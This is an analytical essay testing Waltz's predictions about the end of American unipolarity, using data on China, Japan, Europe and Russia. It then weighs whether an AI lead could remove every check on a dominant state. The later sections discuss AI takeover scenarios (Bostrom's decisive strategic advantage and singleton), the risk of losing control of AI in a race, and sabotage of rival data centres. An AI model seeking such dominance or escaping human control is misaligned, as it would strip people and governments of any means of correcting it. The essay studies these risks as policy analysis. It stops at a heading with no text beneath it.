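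Waltz's predictions were least accurate for Japan. In 1993 its economy was about 60 percent the size of America's, and he expected the gap to keep closing, though more slowly. By 2025 the figure had fallen to about 14 percent. Japan kept its military spending near 1 percent of national income for most of that time, but in 2022 its government set a target of 2 percent and decided to buy missiles that could hit targets on the Asian mainland. Waltz had named China's growing forces and doubts about American protection in advance as the reasons for such a change. He also expected Japan's reluctance to acquire nuclear weapons to disappear "as generational memories fade", but Japan still has none more than eighty years after Hiroshima, even though few Japanese now remember the war.

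Waltz's revised forecast for Europe was more accurate than his first. In 1993 he expected some kind of European great power, but in 2000 he thought Europe would remain weak in foreign policy because its governments had to agree before they could act. The European Union's economy is now somewhat larger than China's at market exchange rates, yet no European government took part when American and Russian officials met in Riyadh in February 2025 to discuss the war in Ukraine. Waltz had written that the world would begin to treat Europe as a major force if Britain and France merged their nuclear forces. In July 2025 the two countries declared that they could coordinate those forces, though each kept control of its own.

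Waltz also changed his mind about Russia. In 1993 he expected it to move towards Germany and Japan. In 2000 he thought the United States was pushing it towards China, despite the two countries' long history of border conflict. Russia and China settled their last border disputes in 2004, and annual trade between them rose from about $8 billion in 2000 to about $245 billion in 2024. In February 2022 they announced a friendship with "no limits", and China has since supplied machine tools and electronics that Russian arms factories need. But neither country has promised to fight for the other, and in 2024 many Chinese banks cut back on Russian payments after Washington threatened them with sanctions.

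Waltz predicted that trying to maintain American dominance would be "the surest way to undermine it". Two events support him. In March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan while China was firing missiles into nearby waters, and in May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. China bought Russian destroyers after the first incident and sped up work on advanced weapons after the second. But the United States also supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American customers and investors helped China's economy grow. If American policy hastened China's rise, it probably did so more through trade and investment than by provoking China to arm.

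### A prediction without a date

Waltz headed his discussion "Balancing Power: Not Today but Tomorrow". He gave no date for the new balance of power, and defended the omission by saying that his theory was better at predicting what would happen than when, a limitation he thought common in the social sciences. He expected the new balance to emerge slowly for people living through it, but "in the blink of an eye" by historical standards.

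This defence reasonably describes what the theory covers, but it leaves critics with little to test. Waltz didn't say how likely a new balance was to form in any given year, so no delay could count against him. If the theory implied a 10 percent chance each year, the chance of waiting 35 years without a new balance would be 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5 percent, and a critic could fairly reject the theory after such a wait. If it implied 2 percent a year, the chance would be about 49 percent, and the same wait would prove almost nothing.

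A forecast with no date is also easy to agree with. Waltz noted that William Wohlforth accepted that a balance would return but thought it would take a long time, so they disagreed mainly about timing, which Waltz said his theory could not predict. Waltz also approved of Charles Kegley's suggestion that a return to multipolarity would vindicate realists. That test is too easy to pass, because people who had never heard of balancing also expected China and India to grow.

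In his 1993 article "The Unipolar Illusion," Layne predicted that unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. In 2006 he wrote of his own and Waltz's predictions, "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." He gave three reasons. Other major powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. Internal problems had limited what Russia, China, Germany and Japan could do. And it is harder to balance against a state that is already dominant than against one still trying to become dominant.

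Layne's last reason weakens Waltz's case the most. Waltz's examples, from Charles V to Hitler, were all rulers whom other states stopped short of victory. If those cases are a poor guide to a state that has already won, they could never have supported a confident forecast about the United States. Layne still thought that China's rise might gradually fulfil the prediction, and in 2012 he argued in another article, "This Time It's Real", that unipolarity was ending. He may well have been right by then, though a forecast of a probable event will eventually come true if the forecaster keeps postponing the date.

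Waltz said that critics who counted cases of bandwagoning committed the "numerical fallacy". The objection is reasonable, because a few successful coalitions can matter more than the submission of many small states. But just after making it, Waltz called the "recurrent emergence of balancing behavior" impressive support for his theory. That evidence also depends on how often states balance, so the theory should be weaker if they rarely do.

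Waltz said his theory explained international outcomes better than it explained the behaviour of particular states. Mearsheimer replies in *Reckless States and Realism* that outcomes depend heavily on what the great powers do, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour is unlikely to predict outcomes reliably. In the 1993 forecasts, for example, whether Asia would have one new great power or two depended on Japan's decisions. Waltz expected structural pressure to overcome Japanese reluctance.

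Waltz could have made his theory easier to test by using his own explanation for why balancing against the United States was delayed. He thought balances had formed quickly after earlier great wars because several great powers survived them, whereas the Soviet collapse left no state ready to take the Soviet Union's place. If so, balancing should become noticeably stronger once such a state exists. China was one by about 2010, so the years since then are a better test than the 1990s.

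### Balancing or uneven growth

A dominant state can lose its lead because other states work to end it, or because their economies grow faster for unrelated reasons. Both change the distribution of power in the same way, but only deliberate efforts to catch up support Waltz's claim that unbalanced power "repels", because growth alone could end a lead even if nobody feared the leader. Researchers can distinguish the two by looking at how much of their income states spend on arms, whom they ally with and what they say they want.

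Military spending is the easiest to check. The ratio of Chinese to American military spending equals the ratio of their outputs multiplied by the ratio of the shares they devote to the military. In 2000 China's output was about 12 percent of America's. China spent about 1.8 percent of its income on the military and the United States about 3.1 percent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In 2024 China's output was about 64 percent of America's, and the two shares were 1.7 and 3.4 percent. The calculation for each year is

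2000: 0.12 × (1.8 / 3.1) ≈ 0.07

2024: 0.64 × (1.7 / 3.4) ≈ 0.32

China's military spending rose from about 7 percent of the American level to about 32 percent, entirely because its economy grew. It spent a slightly smaller share of its income on the military than it had in 2000, while the American share went up. A country straining to balance a dominant power would normally increase that share.

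Growth might be a form of balancing. Layne describes "economic prebalancing", in which a state avoids a premature arms race and first narrows the economic and technological gap. He thought China was doing this, and that its talk of a "peaceful rise" showed fear of an American attack before it was ready. But China would have wanted to become rich in any case. By Waltz's figures, its economy had already grown by 9.5 percent a year in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union still checked American power and Washington was friendly to Beijing. American preponderance cannot have caused growth that began before it. Waltz came close to saying this when he wrote that China would become a great power "even without trying very hard".

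China's nuclear forces are better evidence of balancing. SIPRI estimated that China had about 350 warheads in January 2021 and about 600 in January 2025. Waltz argued in 1993 that being able to retaliate with some tens of warheads is enough for deterrence, so by his reasoning much of this expansion was unnecessary. Chinese planners may disagree because American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons could threaten a small force. China has also built missiles and submarines suited to keeping American ships away from its coast. These choices suggest that China was arming with the United States in mind, even though its total military spending rose no faster than its income.

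Alliance patterns are evidence against the prediction. China has one formal ally, North Korea, while the United States has more than thirty. As Chinese power grew, several of China's neighbours moved closer to Washington. The Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023, and Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. These countries balanced against the second-strongest state, which fits Walt's emphasis on nearness and intentions better than the claim that states oppose the strongest.

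Governments have also often said that they want a more balanced world. Russia and China jointly declared their support for multipolarity in 1997. The Quincy Institute's *America Is Too Scared of the Multipolar World* (2023) notes that the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder warned of the "undeniable danger" of American unilateralism, and that Védrine described a world of several poles as the aim of France's entire foreign policy. But France and Germany reduced the share of their income they spent on defence during the 1990s, which suggests that they did not want multipolarity enough to pay for the forces they would need to become a pole. Xi Jinping's complaint in March 2023 that Western countries were encircling and suppressing China deserves more weight, because China was expanding its nuclear forces at the time.

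On this evidence, economic growth explains most of the change in relative power since 1991. Balancing helps explain what China bought with its larger income and why Russia and China overcame their old distrust. But Russia's need for customers and parts after it invaded Ukraine probably did as much as American dominance to bring the two countries together.

### Is the world still unipolar?

Analysts who judge Waltz's prediction also have to decide whether unipolarity has ended. The table compares the United States, China and the highest-ranking other state. The output figures are International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025, and the military figures are SIPRI estimates. The warhead figures exclude retired weapons waiting to be dismantled.

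| Measure | United States | China | Highest other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates, 2025 | $30.6 trillion | $19.4 trillion | Germany, $5.0 trillion |
| Output adjusted for price differences, 2025 | $30.6 trillion | about $41 trillion | India, about $18 trillion |
| Military spending, 2024 | $997 billion | about $314 billion | Russia, about $149 billion |
| Nuclear warheads, January 2025 | about 3,700 | about 600 | Russia, about 4,300 |

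These figures may overstate the military gap, because Chinese soldiers and shipyards cost less. The gap may also widen. Congress authorised about $900 billion for defence in the 2026 fiscal year, and in January 2026 Trump called for $1.5 trillion for the following year. None of the four measures captures a lead in artificial intelligence.

*Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) defines polarity as the distribution of resources that states can use to pursue their aims. Brooks and Wohlforth think the system is still closer to unipolarity than to anything else, because the United States has the strongest military, the largest economy, much of the world's leading technology industry and by far the best alliances. They also accept that American power has new limits. China has made the seas near its coast very dangerous for American forces, and Washington now depends more on its allies to make sanctions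 work.

Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, concludes from the same indicators that unipolarity is over. A comparison with the Cold War supports him. Soviet output never reached half the American level by Maddison's estimates, yet nearly everyone called the Cold War system bipolar. China's output is well above half the American level by either measure in the table. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear parity and a huge army in the middle of Europe, and China has no equivalent of either.

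Brooks and Wohlforth also disagree with Waltz about what a great power needs. Dartmouth's *The Once and Future Superpower* (2016) reports their argument that economic growth no longer produces military power as directly as it once did, which makes it harder for new powers to rise. In 1993 Waltz had concluded nearly the opposite, that nuclear weapons made it easier to become a great power because a country with less than half the leader's economic capacity could still deter it. Waltz had in mind a state that nobody would dare to attack, which China clearly is. Brooks and Wohlforth have in mind one that can send forces around the world, a standard China does not yet meet.

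A third great power is much harder to find. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, counts only the United States and China. India is the usual candidate in Asia, but Foreign Affairs' *What Kind of Great Power Will India Be?* (2025) observes that China's economic and military lead over India has grown considerably in the past two decades. Russia has a great power's nuclear arsenal, but its economy is about a twelfth the size of the American one. If Lind is right, a bipolar system has replaced the unipolar one. Waltz did not forecast this in 2000, but he had always considered bipolar systems more peaceful than multipolar ones.

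Emma Ashford, an American foreign-policy analyst, prefers the phrase "unbalanced multipolarity", according to Gvalia and Lebanidze. In her book *First Among Equals* (2025) she recommends that the United States help its allies become more capable instead of demanding that they comply. Her label allows for large differences in strength among the leading states. It is useful for a government that must deal with Russia, India and Europe as well as China, but it sets a lower standard for great-power status than Waltz did.

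In *The Multipolar Delusion*, Mohan (2026) argues that leaders from Washington to New Delhi are wrong to treat multipolarity as self-evident. He thinks only the United States can still shape the whole system, though Gvalia and Lebanidze report that he describes its power as "shorn of responsibilities". The events of 2026 give him some support. The United States seized Venezuela's president and went to war with Iran, and neither Russia nor China fought to prevent it. Gvalia and Lebanidze reply that China gained because the United States was distracted and used up weapons. Both views may be right, because a rival can benefit from a war it could not stop.

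The Trump administration has accepted part of Waltz's view, at least in words. In January 2025 Marco Rubio, the new secretary of state, called unipolarity "an anomaly" produced by the end of the Cold War, and said the world was bound to return to having several great powers. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 rejects global domination as an American goal and uses the language of the balance of power. It also calls for keeping a military advantage large enough to deter a war over Taiwan, and for American pre-eminence in the Western Hemisphere. Officials who want fewer commitments abroad have a reason to describe the world as multipolar, so their statements are better evidence of the administration's policy than of how power is actually distributed.

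American power is less unbalanced than it was in 2000, mainly in East Asia, and remains almost unchecked in Latin America. Waltz correctly saw in 1993 that China could reduce this imbalance, when its output was still a small fraction of America's. He was much less accurate about how many states would rise with it. The United States widened its economic lead over Japan and Western Europe, the other two candidates he named, so the outcome depended heavily on China's success.

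The delay matters for Waltz's warning about unbalanced power because for roughly two decades no state could seriously check the United States outside that state's own region, and China's growth came too late to protect Iraq. The record also does not show that a dominant state must lose its lead. If China's growth did more to end American unipolarity than other states' fear did, a dominant state whose economy grew as fast as any rival's might keep its lead far longer than Waltz expected.

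## What changes if an AI lead removes every check

A dominant state might keep its lead for a very long time if no rival grew faster. Some writers on artificial intelligence think it could produce such a lead and free the leading state from the limits the United States still faced in the 1990s. If they are right, Waltz's warning would apply to a state with far more freedom than any he had in mind, but some of his reasons would no longer hold.

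### Dominance with and without nuclear deterrence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He was thinking mainly of an AI acting for itself, but other writers apply the term to a state whose lead is large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction. Russia could destroy the United States but could not rule it, so Russia's arsenal does not give it such an advantage.

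*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance that AI might make possible. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, perhaps with much better drones or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, but it would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, for example by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down every missile. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage over Russia or China, but subnuclear dominance could leave a country like Iran defenceless.

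*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small lead might grow large enough to remove every check. Once AI systems can do most AI research, better systems produce still better ones, and the leader moves further ahead. The faster capability grows, the larger the gap that a given lead in time creates. Suppose two countries' systems improve along the same path, with the second three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are 2^(3/12), or about 1.2 times, as capable. If it doubles every month, they are 2³, or 8 times, as capable. These figures are only illustrative, because there is no agreed scale for measuring capability. The follower would also reach the leader's current level three months later, unless the leader used those months to stop it.

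### Why such a lead is disputed

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) doubts that advanced AI would be decisive, arguing that war is too competitive for intelligence to guarantee victory. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception, but also on a gamble that could have left the attacking army surrounded. A better planner might have improved the odds, but would still have had to gamble. New weapons also prompt new defences, as in Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and netting. The need to replace destroyed equipment limits even a superior army.

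These are good reasons to doubt that AI would bring easy victories in a war between modern armies. They are less persuasive if AI speeds up all military research, because the leader could introduce new weapons faster than others could counter them. Weisiger also thinks AI would have no reliable way around air gaps, which keep critical computers off outside networks. But the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 even though their control systems were not connected to the internet.

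The United States does not have a decisive lead over China in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with the best publicly available models whose files companies keep private. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that an American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January. Both comparisons exclude unreleased models, which could matter most in a contest between states.

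The gap in hardware is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and will probably remain about four years behind until 2030.

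Comparing single sites or companies can exaggerate the difference between countries. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States and more than 24 in China, though these totals cover more than AI. Chinese companies also rent foreign computing power equivalent to about a million H100s (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026), roughly twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site. In November, the US government and American AI companies moved to block these rentals, chip smuggling and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). If they succeed, the gap between the two countries' models may widen. China's large investment in electricity could help to narrow it (Yew and Wen, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026).

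The war on Iran in 2026 is further evidence that the United States does not yet have even subnuclear dominance. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the American military used Anthropic's Claude model to support its operations. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz.

### Limits that AI could remove

The table shows how each degree of dominance could affect the main limits on a dominant state.

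| Limit | Subnuclear dominance | Strategic monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' nuclear weapons | Remains | Removed |
| Need for allies | Weaker | Removed if the state can make its own chips |
| Soldiers' lives | Weaker | Mostly removed |
| Exhaustion | Weaker | Removed if controlling others is cheap |
| New rivals | Weaker | Removed while the state can stop other AI projects |
| Voters, courts and officials at home | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

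Nuclear deterrence is the hardest limit to remove. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads it could use to retaliate, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of stopping them all. Even at 99.9 percent per warhead, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one gets through. In practice, failures would often happen together, because one undetected submarine carries many warheads. The attacker also could not fully test its system before relying on it.

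Weisiger thinks no rational government would attempt such a strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make them easier to find. Waltz's point that a few hidden Chinese missiles could deter the United States also depends on how hard the missiles are to find.

The United States could depend on allies for longer than AI enthusiasts expect. Long-range drones and cyberweapons would reduce its need to attack from other countries' territory, which Turkey refused to allow for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But the American lead in AI also depends on allies, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses Dutch machines to make Nvidia's most advanced chips. That dependence would end only when the United States could make the chips at home.

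The risk of losing soldiers is an easier check to remove, and American conduct in the 1990s shows what might follow. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced a withdrawal from Somalia, and American combat forces left within six months. When NATO began bombing Serbia in 1999, Clinton ruled out sending ground troops, and NATO lost no one in combat during the 78-day campaign. He was apparently more willing to fight when few Americans were likely to die. Machines that replaced most soldiers would give leaders the same freedom to fight wars on the ground.

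AI could also weaken both processes that Waltz expected to end American dominance: exhaustion and balancing by other states. Exhaustion would be less likely if, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, AI agents turn capital into labour, so that population matters less. Other states could still try to balance by building their own AI, but according to Amadori and colleagues, the leader could use threats or force to stop their programmes and make its dominance permanent.

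Controlling a foreign population might still be difficult. Weisiger observes that lack of military power was not why the United States failed in Afghanistan and Iraq, and he expects foreign AI propaganda to harden nationalist resistance. This difficulty is a serious limit on a state that wants to govern other countries, but it matters less to one that only wants them to hand over resources or give up a weapon. AI surveillance could also make resistance harder to organise, at home as well as abroad.

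The domestic limits are the least certain because it is unclear who would control the AI. Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, and government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. A company might therefore gain the decisive lead before its government did. Waltz treated states as unitary actors, so his theory would not account for a struggle between the company and the government.

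Machines could also remove a domestic check on power, which is people's ability to refuse orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government with obedient machines would not need such a unit's consent.

### Misuse without an external corrective

If AI removed all these limits, a dominant state that misused its power would face no outside force able to stop it. Earlier dominant states could also do terrible harm, but most eventually weakened or met a rival. With a decisive strategic advantage, a single bad government might be able to keep itself in power and make its policy permanent.

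Suppose again that each new government has an independent 90 percent chance of being restrained. If an unrestrained government always leaves office on time, the world will live under one about a tenth of the time. If it can make itself permanent, the chance that one of the first 20 governments does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Each new government is equally likely to be restrained in both cases, but in the second the world cannot recover from an unrestrained one.

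A restrained government might also be able to make its policy permanent, for example by giving up the most dangerous weapons or building AI systems that enforce limits on its successors. If every government could do this, the outcome would depend only on the first, and the chance of lasting misuse would be only 10 percent. Waltz assumed that no government can bind its successors. AI might weaken that assumption, but other countries would have to trust that the limits were real and that the government could not secretly remove them.

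### Would a state with nothing to fear behave better?

A state that no one can threaten would have no reason to fight for its safety. This is a strong objection, because much of the evidence about dominant states concerns wars that fear helped to cause, such as the invasion of Iraq in Leffler's account. A state with a strategic monopoly could tolerate an Iraqi bomb, since it could destroy or intercept it.

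The earlier calculation about preventive war shows what this objection leaves out. It compared the cost of attacking, *C*, with the chance of a secret weapons programme, *q*, multiplied by the harm the weapon could do, *L*. Now let *b* stand for everything else that a government might gain from an attack, such as prestige, money or the spread of its ideas. It then attacks if

*qL* + *b* > *C*.

A strategic monopoly would make *L* very small, which would remove fear as a reason for war, but it would also make *C* very small. The Bush administration expected the Iraq war to cost about $50 billion, so a victory worth $2 billion in prestige could not have justified it. If the war had cost $1 billion, the same prestige would have justified it even if Iraq posed no danger. Whether a completely safe state behaves better therefore depends on what its leaders want besides safety. Rome destroyed Carthage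 after disarming it, while Ming China mostly left Korea alone.

Such a state might also fight fewer wars because it could get its way without them. Waltz observed that powerful states often achieve peacefully what weaker ones can achieve only by war, if at all. War deaths would then be very low, even if weak countries had lost control of their own policies.

A state with a decisive AI lead would still fear losing it. Even if it felt safe from every existing country, it could treat foreign research as a permanent threat. It would have to watch data centres and chip factories everywhere and be ready to stop any project that might catch up. Waltz expected a dominant state's interests to spread, and the need to police foreign research would be a strong reason for them to do so.

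The closest historical test is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to conquer the Soviet Union, which seems to support the objection, but the monopoly was probably not a decisive advantage, so American restraint may have reflected the danger of failure more than goodwill. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second reader was probably right, since the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946.

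People hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains. Bostrom expects this caution to restrain people, but he thinks many such restraints would not apply to an AI. Even a state governed by people would lack this reason for caution if its advantage were truly decisive, because it would not be gambling.

This objection does not refute the claim that unbalanced power is a potential danger "whoever wields it". But Waltz's stronger expectation that any dominant power will bully weak ones does not follow, because a power that is completely safe loses some motives for harming others along with the obstacles to doing so.

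### Would Waltz's theory still apply?

If one state could command all the others and punish disobedience, the world would be a hierarchy, and Waltz's theory of anarchy would no longer apply. When Waltz asked what could make realism obsolete, he answered, "Changes of the system would do it; changes in the system would not." He regarded nuclear weapons as a change within the system, because states still had to provide for their own security after 1945.

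By this standard, a powerful AI weapon would not end anarchy by itself. A state with subnuclear dominance would still face nuclear rivals it could not command, so Waltz's theory would apply almost unchanged. Other states would have reason to worry about its future conduct, and nuclear powers could resist it.

A strategic monopoly that its holder had not yet used to govern others would be a borderline case. No world authority would exist, and smaller states could still arm against one another, but none could protect itself from the dominant state. Waltz thought balances return because states that look after themselves are rewarded. That pressure would stop working if even the most careful state were helpless, so his prediction that a balance will return would fail before anarchy had formally ended. His point that nobody can guarantee the strong state's future restraint would still hold and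 would matter more.

If the dominant state went on to rule the others, the world would have what Bostrom calls a singleton. Amadori and colleagues quote his definition, a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government with enough power would meet this definition, as would a tyranny. Someone who thinks anarchy is the main cause of war could welcome a world hierarchy, because it might end wars between states, much as most governments keep the peace at home.

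But Waltz based his warning on the American founders' fear of unchecked power at home as well as on his theory of anarchy. That fear applies more directly to a hierarchy than to relations between states. Foreigners under such a government might have no votes, courts or constitution to protect them from its power, and they could not flee to a country beyond its reach. If they did have effective rights and a share in choosing the government, its power would be checked, even though no rival state could balance it.

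Waltz also recognized that hierarchies can be violent. In *Theory of International Politics*, he pointed out that some of the worst killing of the previous two centuries had happened inside states, including China's Taiping Rebellion, which may have killed 20 million people, and Stalin's purges. He also argued that the more power a central authority has, the more reason others have to fight for control of it. With an AI lead, that fight could begin before the hierarchy existed, either between a government and the company that built the system or among officials who could give the system orders. Other countries would have to live with the winner but might have no say in who it was.

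## Realist objections to seeking decisive AI superiority

Some people who expect AI to remove the checks on a dominant state want the United States and its allies to gain that dominance first, because they fear that China otherwise will. Their strategies would deliberately create the kind of power that Waltz warned about. Realists can therefore use his arguments against these strategies, though one of the best replies is also realist.

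### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military case for seeking a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares such a lead with the technological lead of the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He expects it would let the leading country defeat even nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines and building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

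Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety. A two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months to make sure it can control its systems, which a two-month lead would not allow. Once an American victory is certain, he would offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

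Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of AI chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until its isolated adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", whereas Waltz had expected the unipolarity that began that year to be brief.

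In his later essays, Amodei worries more about what democracies might do with this power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he doubts that existing political systems are mature enough to wield it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the essay's central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would open the coalition to any country that met its standards and make autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures. But the coalition would still deny chips to adversaries and try to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. These revisions would protect citizens of democracies from their own governments, but would give China no new way to restrain the coalition.

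### Alarm before the lead is secure

Both strategies involve a dangerous period in which the leader is openly seeking superiority but its rivals can still act to stop it. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and Chinese officials can read this too. Waltz's claim that unbalanced power "repels" applies especially strongly here, because the rival does not have to guess whether the leader wants dominance.

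Aschenbrenner expects a limited period before one country pulls irreversibly ahead, during which there will be a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters. The deal he proposes is partly meant to prevent such attacks, but the United States would offer it only once it was sure to win. If a rival expects an offer only when it can no longer refuse, it has a reason to act earlier.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn this into an argument against racing at all. They start from two assumptions that motivate a race, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. If Chinese leaders share these assumptions, they should see an American project as a threat to their state's survival and be willing to take great risks to stop it. They do not need to prove these assumptions,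 because anyone who rejects them loses the main reason to race. Their target was the top recommendation made in 2024 by a commission that advises Congress on China, a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI (AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*).

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, that a race between them is worth 2 to each, and that holding back while the other races is worth 0. If winning alone is worth 12, racing is always better. But if winning alone is worth only 6, because it brings a risk of war and of losing control of the AI, a side that expects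 restraint from the other with probability *p* should hold back when

10*p* > 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3.

The dispute with Aschenbrenner is therefore partly about how good it would be to win, and also about whether each side could check on the other. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and that inspectors could easily distinguish it from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the leading American companies earn their money from the same models they are trying to make superintelligent.

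### Sabotage and preventive war

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that rivals would attack a project that threatened to dominate them, and they try to base a stable peace on the threat of such attacks. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Their starting point is almost the same as Waltz's account of self-help.

A government worried by a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It could then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil a model's training. After that, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could not prevent this. They argue that nobody can defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. They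 want governments to agree on what each kind of attack would mean, put data centres far from cities, allow inspections and promise not to fortify their sites. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they limited missile defences.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence when another country's training run had become a bid for dominance. Sabotage might only delay the project, in which case the attacker would have to repeat it. China has so far responded to American chip controls by smuggling chips, making its own and renting computing power abroad. But its best models are only months behind American ones, so it has not yet faced the large disadvantage that Hendrycks and colleagues say a superpower would refuse to accept.

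Weaker states have rarely started preventive wars, but Japan did in December 1941, when it attacked the United States a few months after Washington had cut off Japan's oil supply. The US economy was about five times as large as Japan's, and Japanese leaders thought their position would only get worse. China has better reasons for caution than Japan had, since it can make some of its own chips and a war could become nuclear. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it.

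Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that researchers disagree greatly about how likely preventive war is. They place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a 2025 paper by Zachary Burdette and other RAND researchers at the low end. In his Perry World House paper, Alex Weisiger doubts that AI would be decisive, which also implies a low risk if governments agree with him, though they may not. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw Google DeepMind, a corporate laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

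A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *d* be the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage and *t* the chance that it would then destroy its rival's independence, a harm of *H*. If an attack would succeed with probability *s* and cost the rival *K*, a rational rival attacks when

*sdtH* > *K*.

Suppose an attack has an even chance of success and would harm the rival a quarter as much as losing its independence would. The rival should attack only if *d* × *t* is above 0.5. If it puts *d*, the chance of a decisive advantage, at 90 percent and *t* at 70 percent, the product is 0.63 and it attacks. If it puts *d* at only 30 percent, it should not attack even if it puts *t* at 90 percent. Expecting such a war therefore means expecting the rival to be confident in AI's military power as well as distrustful of the leader.

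### Dangers that Waltz's theory does not explain

Waltz's own reasoning covers the alarm, the doubts about future restraint and the temptation of preventive war. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a race could lead to a loss of control over AI. That objection depends on how hard such systems are to control, and a state with no rivals could also lose control of them.

Rivalry encourages haste. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In this respect, a secure lead could make the world safer, as Aschenbrenner argues, whereas the balanced rivalry that realists usually prefer could make it more dangerous. But the physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The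 AGI Entente Delusion* that seeking the lead is against America's security interests.

The remaining danger Katzke and Futerman identify is to liberal democracy, because the officials or executives in charge of a superintelligence project might escape the control of voters and courts. Waltz's appeal to the American founders applies to this worry better than his theory of states does.

### Why proponents would still race

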